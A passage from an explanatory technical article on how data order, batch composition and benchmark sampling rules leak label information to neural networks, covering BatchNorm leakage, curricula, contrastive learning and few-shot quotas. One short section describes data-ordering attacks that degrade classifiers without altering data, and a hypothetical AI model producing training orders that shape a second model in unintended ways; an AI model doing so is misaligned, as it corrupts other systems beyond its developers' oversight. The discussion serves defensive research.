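LeDoux also tried to measure the contribution of order directly. The procedure saves the network at the start of an epoch and records the average gradient over that epoch. It then returns to the saved state three times, runs an epoch in a new random order each time, and averages the three results. The part of the original gradient that lies along this average is the *content component*, and the remainder, at right angles to it, is the *ordering component*. The ordering component's share is

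$$\frac{\|g_{\text{ordering}}\|^2}{\|g_{\text{actual}}\|^2}.$$

This share averaged 83% for the stride order, 84% for fixed random, 87% for fresh random and 89% for sorted answers. These figures don't show that about 85% of what a network learns comes from order. With fresh shuffling, the original epoch is just a fourth random order, so the 87% measures how far one shuffle strays from the average of three others. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, probably adds to the difference. The share was also higher in the two networks that failed than in the two that succeeded. LeDoux acknowledges that the component includes noise and that its size doesn't show whether an order is useful.

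LeDoux nevertheless describes the shares as lower bounds, which seems backwards. Three shuffles give only a noisy estimate of the content direction, and projecting a gradient onto a slightly wrong direction usually makes the content component look too small and the ordering component too large. If the noise in different shuffles is unrelated, as LeDoux assumes, a measured share of 87% under fresh shuffling corresponds to a true share of about 74%.

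A separate measurement estimated the correction $\eta H_B g_A$ at individual steps. In the three runs that didn't sort by answer, the correction was 30 to 55 times as long as the observed gradient and almost identical to the estimated gradient that B would have had without the step on A. LeDoux interprets this as two huge forces nearly canceling. But LeDoux calculated that estimate by adding the correction to the observed gradient, so the two had to be similar whenever the correction was much larger than the observed gradient. A correction of that size also suggests that the approximation behind the formula is inaccurate. In addition, the formula assumes plain gradient steps, which AdamW doesn't take.

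The accuracy results don't depend on either measurement, but they have other limits. LeDoux ran fresh random order on only one seed, compared with six for each of the successful orders. All six fixed random runs and five of the six stride runs generalized within 700 epochs. All four orders used the same training settings, so fresh random order might have done better with different ones.

The effect was also much smaller when data were plentiful. With the prime 97, networks trained on 26.5% of all pairs generalized with stride, fixed random and fresh random orders. Averaged over five seeds, fixed random order took 230 epochs and fresh shuffling took 253. When LeDoux weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, these times rose to 1,206 and 1,776 epochs.

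Modular addition may also be unusually well suited to learning from data order. LeDoux points out that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains frequencies that are useful for the task, which is why an arbitrary shuffle worked. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of photographs or text. No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026.

### What curricula add

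An older way to teach through order is *curriculum learning*, which presents easy examples first. In the largest test, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020, *When Do Curricula Work?*) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked images by how reliably other networks classified them without having trained on them. They began training with either the easiest or the hardest images and gradually added the rest. As a control, they also added images in random order.

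With a normal training budget, no order gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary shuffling. Many of the 180 growth schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of many attempts will usually beat an average by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline, and the apparent advantage disappeared.

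Easy-first training did beat ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, when training was limited to about five passes through the data. The gain was larger with only one pass. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) shows a similar pattern in one theoretical setting, where a curriculum speeds up learning but only modestly improves the final result.

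Easy-first training also won by a large margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the mislabeled images, so the gain there came from choosing better data and is little evidence about the effect of order.

These experiments don't directly contradict LeDoux's. Wu and colleagues drew random batches from whatever images were available at each stage, so they never repeated one fixed sequence. LeDoux argues that this randomness would have canceled the effect. But the curriculum results do show that when a network sees easy and hard examples usually makes little difference to ordinary image classification.

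A curriculum meant to sort data by difficulty can also sort it by something else, such as class. Suppose that cats are easier to recognize than dogs, and that the easiest fifth of a balanced dataset is 80% cats. A network that always answers "cat" then scores 80% in the first stage but 50% on a balanced test, so progress early in training may reflect only the mix of classes. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, avoided this by keeping the classes in the same proportions at every stage. Wu and colleagues also gave priority to class balance, so they did not follow their difficulty ranking exactly.

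Balancing classes doesn't control for other features that correlate with difficulty. In text, short documents and documents from a particular source, such as children's books, may score as easy. A curriculum might then help because the network trained on short texts first or spent longer on one source, rather than because the texts were easy. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the mix of lengths and sources the same at every stage, or run a control that follows the curriculum's schedule of lengths and sources but picks texts of each kind without regard to difficulty.

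### Orders chosen to do harm

Training order can do harm, even though most curricula make little difference. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that someone who controls only the order of the training data can sharply reduce a classifier's test accuracy. The attack changes no examples or labels, so inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong.

LeDoux worries that something similar could happen without an attacker. If developers optimize one model to prepare training data that improves a second model's performance, the first could learn to produce orders that shape the second in ways nobody intended. No experiment has shown this, and LeDoux's results come from orders chosen by hand or produced by a single shuffle. The proposed safeguard would require few resources. A separate process, outside the first model's control, would randomize the order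 before training.

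## How do examples in the same batch leak information to each other?

Most networks compute the output for each example separately, so the examples in a batch affect one another only through the weights, which gradient descent updates using the average of their gradients. *Batch normalization*, or BatchNorm, is a layer that rescales each example's activations (the numbers passing through the network) using the mean and variance of the batch. It became popular because it speeds up the training of deep networks, but it also makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. If those images carry information about its label, the network can learn to use that information instead of the image, which is called *batch leakage*.

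### How BatchNorm mixes examples

Take a single activation with values $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ across a batch of $m$ examples. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, gives the calculation as

$$\mu_B = \frac1m \sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_B = \sqrt{\frac1m \sum_i (x_i - \mu_B)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B} + \beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. In image networks, the mean and variance also run over all positions in each image.

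Suppose three examples have the values 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.82, so with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the outputs are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third value is 9 instead of 3, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to 3.56, and the outputs become −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The second value is still 2, but its output has fallen from 0 to −0.56.

The mean and variance of the current batch are its *batch statistics*. At test time, a network normally uses *population statistics*, which estimate the mean and variance over the whole training set, usually with a moving average collected during training. With a stored mean of 2, the second example gets an output of 0 whatever else is in the batch. So a network that relies on the other examples in a batch during training can't use them at test time.

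Lian and Liu (2018), in *Revisit Batch Normalization*, write out what such a network minimizes during training:

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \ell\big(F_W^B(x),\, y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of batches that can occur, and $F_W^B(x)$ is the output for $x$ when it is in batch $B$. BatchNorm makes this output depend on the other examples in $B$, so changing the set of batches changes the training problem. Without BatchNorm, the output would be $F_W(x)$, and dividing the same examples into different batches of equal size would not change the average loss.

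This usually does little harm. In random batches, an example's batch-mates carry almost no information about its label and mostly add noise. Some of that noise is useful. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, trained a ResNet-50 with different numbers of images sharing their statistics, and the validation error was lowest at 32 to 128 images. Problems start when examples are grouped into batches in a pattern.

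### One image per class

Suppose every batch contains one cat and one dog, and one activation measures how dog-like a picture is, with negative values for cats and positive values for dogs. With only two values, BatchNorm turns the larger into +1 and the smaller into −1 (ignoring $\epsilon$). A blurred picture's score of 0.1 becomes −1 if the other picture is a clear dog that scores 2, but +1 if it is a clear cat that scores −2. The layer has assigned the blurred picture to the opposite class from the other picture in its batch.

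When every batch contains one cat and one dog, comparing their scores can improve accuracy a lot. If cats score −1 on average and dogs +1, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of a picture's own score gives the right class 84% of the time. Labeling the higher-scoring picture as the dog gets both right 92% of the time.

Hajaj and Gillies (2018), in *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, found the same effect in real networks. They trained on balanced batches, with exactly one image of each class, and tested the networks in two ways: on single images with population statistics, and on balanced batches with batch statistics. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and three random selections of classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The error rates were:

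| Dataset | Random training batches, single test images | Balanced training batches, single test images | Balanced training and test batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20-layer network) | 4.45% | 4.47% | 0.97% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.97% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 7.3% | 7.34% | 3.32% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 10.1% | 10.14% | 6.74% |

Balanced test batches cut the error by about 80% with ten classes but by only a third with 100, since knowing that each class occurs once narrows the choice less when many images are uncertain. Hajaj and Gillies acknowledge that no one could get these error rates in practice, because putting together a balanced test batch requires knowing the labels.

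Another experiment tested how a network used the other images in a batch. It started with a balanced CIFAR-10 batch of ten images that the network classified confidently. An image that the network had misclassified on its own then replaced each of the ten in turn. Every time, the network assigned it to the class that was now missing, so the same image received ten different labels. An image that the network recognized confidently kept its correct label in all ten positions. When two uncertain images were substituted at once, the network chose only from the two missing classes, though it sometimes gave both images the same label.

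The network does something like the card counting described earlier, except that nobody reveals the answers. It classifies clear examples by their content, and for unclear ones it relies on batch composition, using its own confident classifications to infer which classes are already taken.

The swap test used one batch and very few images, but the error rates suggest that the behavior is widespread. It is less clear how much of it the networks had to learn, because in the cat-and-dog example the arithmetic of BatchNorm produces the effect without any training on balanced batches. Giving balanced batches to networks trained on random ones would have separated the effect of training from that of the arithmetic, but Hajaj and Gillies report no such test.

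### Two images per class

Balanced training batches did no harm when Hajaj and Gillies tested on single images, but Ioffe found a batch pattern that was harmful. Ioffe trained Inception v3, another image network, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with batches of 32 images. Each batch contained two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes, an arrangement researchers use when they want a network to compare images of the same class.

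The network classified 78.3% of test images correctly when trained on ordinary random batches, but only 67% when trained on paired batches. With paired batches, accuracy on the training images was also low, at 72.8%, and fell late in training. Ioffe suspected that the network had learned to label images that come with a partner of the same class. To test this, Ioffe gave it test batches with two images for each of 25 labels and used those batches' statistics, and accuracy rose to 76.5%.

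The two designs probably had different effects because balanced batches resemble the whole dataset more closely than paired batches do. A balanced batch has the same mix of classes as the full training set, so its statistics should be close to the population statistics, and switching to the population statistics at test time changes little. A paired batch contains at most 16 of the 1,000 classes. Pairing also gives every image, including the easy ones, a partner from the same class, so the network has more opportunity to rely on that partner.

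In Ioffe's test, the network might have done better because it was using batch statistics again, as in training, and not because the images came in pairs. Wu and Johnson repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 and also tested random batches with batch statistics, a control that Ioffe's test lacked. The network did well on paired batches but poorly on random batches and poorly with population statistics, so its performance depended on the pairing.

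### Correlated batches that nobody designed

Leakage can also arise from how software divides work among graphics processors (GPUs). Wu and Johnson studied Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in a picture by proposing many regions and classifying each one. They added BatchNorm to the part that classifies regions. Software normally computes BatchNorm separately on each GPU, so with one picture per GPU, each region shared statistics only with other regions from the same picture.

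They measured performance by average precision for the predicted boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Normalization of the regions | Pictures per GPU in training | Statistics at test time | Box average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate on each GPU | 1 | Population | 30.7 |
| Separate on each GPU | 2 | Population | 40.1 |
| Separate on each GPU | 1 | Batch | 41.5 |
| Separate, with regions shuffled across GPUs | 1 | Population | 41.7 |
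| Shared across all GPUs | Not given | Population | 41.7 |
| None | 2 | Not applicable | 41.1 |

Shuffling the regions across GPUs during training raised the score by 11 points, and so did keeping the correlated batches and using batch statistics at test time. Wu and Johnson consider the second method legitimate here, because a detector always receives all the regions of a picture together. The regions of one picture contain real information about one another, and the score was low because the network had this information during training but not at test time.

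Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) may have come across the same problem in *Dissecting Image Crops*. They trained a network to predict which of 16 positions in a photograph a small patch came from, using clues such as the color fringes that lenses produce near the edges of an image. When all 64 patches in a batch came from the same position, accuracy was unnaturally high in training but not in validation. The effect didn't occur with a batch size of one, and it disappeared when they moved patches between batches so that every batch contained all 16 positions equally often.

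The researchers suspected BatchNorm but didn't study the effect systematically. The explanation is plausible, because one patch gives only a faint clue and a network that can combine 64 patches from the same position has much more information. The final network, trained on mixed batches, was right only about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Replacing the BatchNorm layers would have tested the cause more directly.

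### Why contrastive learning is especially exposed

In *contrastive learning*, a network learns from images without human labels. The training program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colors. A network turns one version into a vector called the query, $q$. It then has to find the vector of the other version, the matching key $k_+$, among many keys from other images. A common loss is

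$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+ / \tau)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and the sum runs over all the keys, including the matching one. Matching is only an exercise. Researchers want the network to learn features that are useful for other tasks, such as recognizing objects.

In this task, the model has to identify which two vectors came from the same image, not what the image shows. It can lower the loss by using anything that links the two vectors, which can include shared batch statistics.

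He, Fan and colleagues (2019) report this problem with their method, MoCo, in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. They divided each batch of 256 images among eight GPUs and normalized the 32 images on each GPU separately. A query and its matching key were always on the same GPU, so their normalization statistics came from two versions of the same 32 images. The wrong keys came from a stored queue of earlier batches and had been normalized with other images. The statistics could therefore act as what He and colleagues call a "signature" of the group containing the matching key.

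They solved this by shuffling the images among the GPUs before computing the keys and restoring the original order afterwards, so that a query and its key got their statistics from different groups of images. Without shuffling, accuracy on the matching exercise quickly rose above 99.9%, while the learned features soon became worse at distinguishing ImageNet classes in a separate test. Shuffling changes which images share statistics but not the images themselves, so this is good evidence that the statistics were responsible.

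The damage is sometimes smaller. In *Exponential Moving Average Normalization for Self-supervised and Semi-supervised Learning*, Cai, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) trained MoCo for 100 epochs. A classifier built on its features scored 52.5% without shuffling and 54.4% with it.

Contrastive predictive coding, a related method, cuts an image into overlapping patches and trains a network to predict the features of the lower patches from those above, without seeing the lower ones. In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) found that BatchNorm made the features of large models less useful. They hypothesized that the batch statistics, which include the hidden patches, gave the network information about them. Replacing BatchNorm with layer normalization, which uses no other examples, raised accuracy by about two points.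 They don't report testing this hypothesis, and layer normalization may have helped in other ways.

A speech version of the method had a similar problem. *Unsupervised pretraining transfers well across languages* (2020) reports that training was unstable and sometimes reached poor solutions, which it attributes to BatchNorm leaking information between past and future stretches of sound. The solution was again a normalization that shares no statistics across the sequence.

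### Did BYOL depend on its batch?

Batch statistics might also help a network learn content. In 2020, researchers debated whether this explained the success of BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a method that trains on matching pairs of images but no mismatched ones. One network predicts the vector that a second, slowly updated copy produces for another version of the same image. The two could achieve a perfect score by giving every image the same vector, a failure called *collapse*, and it was unclear why they didn't.

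Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)*, a blog post by Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht, argued that BYOL can learn without explicit negative examples because of BatchNorm. After normalization, the vectors in a batch can't all be the same, so the network has to learn how each image differs from the batch average. The other images in the batch in effect serve as the negative examples.

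Fetterman and Albrecht trained small networks for ten epochs with and without BatchNorm in BYOL's final layers. Accuracy was 57.7% with BatchNorm, 29.4% with layer normalization and 28.3% with no normalization in those layers. A random baseline reached 28.8%. Without BatchNorm, the vectors of different images had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With BatchNorm, the similarity was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for versions of the same image.

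Richemond, Grill and colleagues, including several of BYOL's inventors, disagreed in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (2020). They confirmed that removing every BatchNorm layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, the level of guessing. But they thought BatchNorm mattered mainly because it corrected badly scaled starting weights. To test this, they used BatchNorm once, before training, to set the initial scales, and then removed it. BYOL reached 65.7%, so it had not collapsed. When they instead replaced BatchNorm with group normalization, which works on one image at a time, and standardized the weights, accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 74.3% for the original.

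This disproves the claim that BYOL needs batch statistics. The statistics may still have contributed when they were present, because a network may avoid collapse in more than one way. Fetterman and Albrecht had found that a different optimizer or weight decay allowed some learning without BatchNorm, though with much worse results. Replacing BatchNorm also took some care. Richemond and colleagues changed three training settings along with the layers, and BYOL failed when Cai and colleagues tried group normalization alone.

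Even if Fetterman and Albrecht had been right, batch-mates would have helped BYOL learn content, so it would not have been exploiting its batches in the sense used here. The accuracies measure how well a simple classifier can recognize single images from the learned features.

### Comparing the remedies

One way to reduce leakage is to change which examples share statistics, either by shuffling examples across GPUs, as in MoCo, or by splitting up a batch. Ioffe split the paired batches so that each half held one image from every pair, then normalized the halves separately, which raised accuracy from 67% to 77.4%. This method takes little computation, but it requires knowing the pattern in the batch. Splitting also becomes impractical when a batch contains many images of each class.

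Synchronized BatchNorm computes one set of statistics over all GPUs. It worked as well as shuffling for Mask R-CNN, where pictures on different GPUs were unrelated. It can't help if the whole batch is correlated, as when all 64 patches come from one position. It also doesn't fully fix the leak in MoCo, because the wrong keys come from earlier batches and so still have different statistics from the right key. The difference should be smaller, though, since statistics over 256 images vary less from batch to batch than those over 32.

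**Moving averages.** Using only moving averages throughout training makes the weights grow without limit, because gradient descent keeps making changes that the normalization then cancels. Ioffe's *Batch Renormalization* avoids this by adding a correction:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}\, r + d, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_B - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the moving averages. The batch statistics cancel, leaving $(x_i - \mu)/\sigma$. But the training program treats $r$ and $d$ as constants when it computes the gradient, so the gradient still takes the batch into account and training remains stable. Batch-mates can therefore influence the weight updates but, apart from limits on $r$ and $d$, not one another's outputs. On the paired batches, this restored accuracy to 78.5%, the same as with random batches.

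Layer, group and instance normalization remove this form of leakage completely because they normalize each example separately. They take slightly more compute to run than a trained BatchNorm layer, which only applies fixed numbers, and they don't always work as well.

Cai and colleagues compared most of these options in methods where a "student" network learns from a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Besides MoCo and BYOL, they used FixMatch, in which the teacher guesses labels for unlabeled images. Their own proposal, EMAN, keeps BatchNorm in the student but gives the teacher moving-average statistics. That is possible because no gradients pass through the teacher. The figures are ImageNet accuracies with 10% of the labels:

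| Normalization | FixMatch | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm, separate on each GPU | 58.9% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| BatchNorm, shuffled in the teacher | 55.8% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| Synchronized BatchNorm | 52.0% | 53.3% | 55.4% |
| Group normalization | 63.3% | 49.3% | Failed |
| Instance normalization | 61.3% | 46.5% | Failed |
| EMAN | 69.2% | 55.8% | 56.2% |

EMAN did best in all three, but these scores don't measure leakage alone. Group normalization can't leak information between images, yet it did worse in MoCo than unshuffled BatchNorm. EMAN also makes the teacher's statistics consistent with its averaged weights, which may explain part of its advantage.

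### Which networks are still exposed?

The transformers behind most language models usually normalize each position in a text separately, so they don't have this problem. Some have other layers through which examples can interact, such as those that route words to a limited number of "experts". The batch can also affect a language model's output through rounding. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared running a prompt alone with running it in a batch of 50. The most probable next token changed for 1.0% of prompts, because the software can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The model did not learn to exploit this effect.

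Convolutional image networks with BatchNorm are still vulnerable to leakage during training whenever related examples share a batch. Wu and Johnson suggest that frames from the same video and experiences from the same reinforcement learning episode could cause problems, though they didn't test either. If the network uses population statistics at test time, it may perform poorly on individual images, but the other images in a batch can't affect its predictions.

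*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained network to new conditions. One simple form recomputes the BatchNorm statistics from the test images. Wu and Johnson tried this on deliberately degraded ImageNet images, using 1,000 to compute new statistics and the rest for testing. The error fell from 64.4% to 52.5% on noisy images and from 40.8% to 33.1% on images with altered contrast. Other methods use the statistics of the current test batch directly, so each prediction again depends on the other images in the batch.

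That works only if the batch is large and varied enough to represent the new conditions. When the same class appears many times in a row, as in the earlier landmark photographs, the batch average contains much of what identifies the class, and BatchNorm subtracts it. In the cat-and-dog example, if a batch holds only two clear dogs, with scores of 2.0 and 1.8, BatchNorm changes the scores to +1 and −1, so the network would call one of the dogs a cat.

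## When does the sampling rule give the answer away?

Building balanced test batches like Hajaj and Gillies' requires knowing the labels, and many standard benchmarks have the same weakness. Benchmark builders decide how many examples of each class to include in a classification task and where the wrong answers come from in a matching task. If those decisions depend on the labels, they can help a model predict the labels. Shuffling the examples usually doesn't remove this cue, so the rule that selects them has to change.

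### Equal numbers of queries per class

In a few-shot test, a classifier gets a handful of labeled examples of new classes, the *support set*, and must label a *query set*. A typical test has five classes and 75 queries, 15 per class. An *inductive* method classifies each query separately, while a *transductive* method classifies all 75 together and can be up to ten points more accurate. Some of that advantage is legitimate, since unlabeled images show how the classes cluster. But Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, argue that part of it comes from every class having the same number of queries.

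PT-MAP, the most accurate method at the time, uses the class counts explicitly. It builds a table with a row for each query and a column for each class, then, without seeing the queries' true labels, rescales the entries until every class receives exactly a fifth of the total. If a query looks slightly more like a dog than a wolf but the dog column already has its fifth, the method can label it a wolf.

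Another method, TIM, includes a softer version in its loss. Let $\hat p_k$ be the average probability that the method gives to class $k$ over the whole query set. TIM rewards a high entropy of these averages,

$$H(\hat p) = -\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k = \log K - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, u),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $u$ gives every class the same share, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\hat p$ is from $u$. The reward is highest when the predictions are spread evenly. TIM can't simply drop this term, because it also stops the method from putting every query into one class.

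To remove the balance, Veilleux and colleagues drew new class proportions for each task from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions. The total stayed at 75 queries. These are the accuracies on mini-ImageNet, a common few-shot benchmark, with five labeled examples per class and a ResNet-18:

| Method | Equal counts | Random counts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | about 80% | 80.1% |
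| PT-MAP | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 82.1% | 81.6% |

PT-MAP fell from well above the inductive method to well below it. More than half of the transductive methods did worse overall than the inductive baselines. TIM would have lost about 18 points if Veilleux and colleagues had not retuned the weight of its entropy term.

A quota severely limits accuracy when the true class sizes are uneven. If the true counts are 30, 20, 15, 5 and 5, a perfect classifier that must assign 15 queries to each class can get at most 55 of the 75 right. Averaged over the random proportions in this experiment, the maximum accuracy is about 76%. PT-MAP never scored above 74% on any of the three benchmarks, even with 20 labeled examples per class, so the quota probably limited its accuracy.

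A fair rule therefore varies the counts at random and does not reveal them. But someone has to choose how uneven the counts are, and that choice affects how the methods rank. Under severe imbalance, SimpleShot beat most of the transductive methods.

Even with random counts, all five classes appear in about 99% of tasks under the settings used here. The tasks therefore still mostly follow another assumption of standard benchmarks, that the query set contains exactly the classes in the support set. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) points out that this assumption may not hold in practice.

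*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. On its own, CLIP averaged 65.2% accuracy over 11 datasets. TransCLIP, a transductive method built on it, reached 70.3% when it processed whole datasets with every class present, but only 38.9% on batches of 64 images from one to four classes. Another method, designed for batches with few classes, scored 70.3% with two to ten classes but only 29.5% with all of them. Each method in effect assumed the batch composition on which its inventors had tested it.

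Zanella and colleagues' method, StatA, keeps its estimate of what a class looks like close to the text description when few images seem to belong to that class. Its average improvement over CLIP ranged from 2.2 to 5.1 points across the seven batch settings.

*PRiSM* (2026) reports that balanced tests are still standard. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that imbalance still makes some transductive methods collapse. The damage can also be modest, as in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (2026), where joint prediction gained 4.9 points on balanced batches and 3.1 when the most common class was 20 times as frequent as the rarest.

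Balanced sampling gives away the most when every answer occurs exactly once. In *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model must match 200 recordings of brain activity to the 200 images people were viewing. With one model, choosing the best image for each recording separately gave 13.7% accuracy, while choosing the best one-to-one pairing of all recordings and images gave 34.1%, using the same similarity scores. With a second model, pairing raised accuracy from 20.1% to 40.2% when all the recordings were matched together, but only to 22.0% when they were matched 25 at a time against all 200 images. With so few recordings, the rule that no image may appear twice excludes very few options.

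### Batches that mix sources

Embedding models turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can find passages relevant to a query. Developers usually train them with the contrastive loss described earlier, using the passages that belong to other queries in the batch as *in-batch negatives*.

The training pairs come from many sources, such as forum titles with their posts and paper titles with their abstracts. If a batch mixes them, a model can reject most negatives by recognizing the source. In a batch of 16,384 pairs drawn equally from ten recognizable sources, guessing at random gives a loss of $\ln 16{,}384 \approx 9.7$. A model that can only tell the sources apart narrows the choice to about 1,638 passages, which lowers the loss to 7.4 without learning which abstract goes with which title. If the whole batch comes from one source, recognizing the source doesn't lower the loss.

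*Nomic Embed* (2024) therefore fills each batch of 16,384 pairs from a single source to discourage "source-specific shortcuts". In *Arctic-Embed*, Merrick, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time, and found that it improved retrieval. They concluded that how they sampled the data and chose the negatives mattered more for improvement than using more data or larger batches.

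This supports the remedy more than the explanation. Passages from one source also tend to be closer in topic, so single-source batches contain harder negatives, and that could help even if the model had never relied on style. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) went further, dividing sources into clusters of similar texts, but offers no conclusive theory of why this works. A more direct test would train one model on mixed batches and another on single-source batches, then compare how well each picks the right passage from both kinds of batch. A model that relies on source should lose much more accuracy between the mixed batch and the single-source batch than one that doesn't.

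Developers have widely adopted the practice anyway. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) groups batches by dataset, whereas earlier models grouped them by task type. Takehi et al. (2025) found in *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* that training on one dataset at a time worked better than training on all of them at once. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a family of models for text, images, video and, in one version, audio, uses single-source batches partly to reduce "modality shortcuts". In a mixed batch, a model given a query that asks for a video could reject every text passage without using the passages' content.

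The drawback of single-source batches is that they contain more *false negatives*, correct answers that the loss treats as wrong. The problem is worst for datasets with few classes, because each query's correct answer is also correct for every other query of the same class. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) warns that in-batch negatives can mislead a model on classification and clustering data for this reason. One dataset of internet memes has only two categories, hateful and not hateful. If they are equally common, about half of the supposed negatives in a batch from that dataset are correct answers.

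*Learning from Failures* (2026) reduces such collisions by merging the meme dataset with three other image datasets before drawing batches. But this brings back some of the source cue, since a meme looks different from a news photograph. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) excludes negatives in the query's class from the loss, which requires class labels.

Searching for harder negatives makes the problem worse, because the passages most similar to the right answer include other right answers. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) compared three techniques: removing likely false negatives, searching for hard ones, and grouping similar examples into batches. None gave consistent gains alone, and the best results came from using all three. In a fair batch, the negatives would therefore come from the same source as the right answer and include no other right answers, but it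 is difficult to find all of those to exclude them.

### Negatives about something else

A similar problem affected BERT, a language model from 2018. Besides filling in missing words, BERT trained on *next-sentence prediction*, which meant deciding whether one passage followed another in the original text. As *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) describes, the second passage was the true continuation half of the time and a random passage from the training texts otherwise. A random passage is usually about something else, so a model can do well by checking whether the topics match, without understanding how one sentence leads to the next.

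*ALBERT* (2019), a smaller successor, replaced BERT's task with *sentence-order prediction*. Each example contains two consecutive passages from the same document, swapped in half of the examples, so the topic is the same either way. Models trained on BERT's task performed no better than chance on the new one, which is strong evidence that they had learned topic and not order. Models trained on the new task did reasonably well on BERT's.

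The new rule leaves other cues. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) gives the example of two sentences about an archaeologist, one mentioning a birth in 1927 and the other a job that began in 1960. The dates alone suggest the order. This seems less serious than the topic cue, since human readers also use dates to follow a story. The swap also produces some pairs that read equally well in either order, so even a perfect reader would sometimes have to guess.

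### When popularity predicts the label

*Link prediction* is the task of predicting which items in a network are connected, such as which proteins interact or which people know each other. A common benchmark hides some of the real links, adds an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs, and tests whether a model can tell them apart. This benchmark is flawed because popular items appear far more often in the real links than in the random pairs. An item with 18 links appears 18 times in the list of links but only once in the list of items from which the random pairs are drawn.

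Suppose a network has 1,000 proteins. A hundred "hubs" have 18 partners each, and the other 900 proteins have two each. The hubs account for half of the link ends (1,800 of 3,600). If the links otherwise join proteins at random, about 75% of them involve at least one hub. Only about 19% of random unconnected pairs do, because $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of them contain no hub. The rule "linked if either protein is a hub" is therefore right for 75% of the links and 81% of the non-links, an average accuracy of 78%. Yet it doesn't distinguish one hub's partners from another's, and this network has no pattern to learn beyond how many partners each protein has.

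*Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 90 real networks. Its baseline scores a possible link by multiplying the two items' *degrees* (the number of links each has). AUC is the probability that a real link scores higher than a non-link, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline's AUC averaged 0.83, and it ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of several neural networks.

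They also derived how the score depends on inequality in the network. If a share $p(k)$ of items has degree $k$, then among the ends of real links the share is

$$p_{\text{pos}}(k) = \frac{k\, p(k)}{\langle k \rangle},$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the average degree. When the logarithm of the degree follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and popular items don't especially seek or avoid one another, their result simplifies to an AUC of $\Phi(\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal degrees, $\sigma = 0$ and the baseline is no better than guessing. At $\sigma = 1$ it already scores 0.84.

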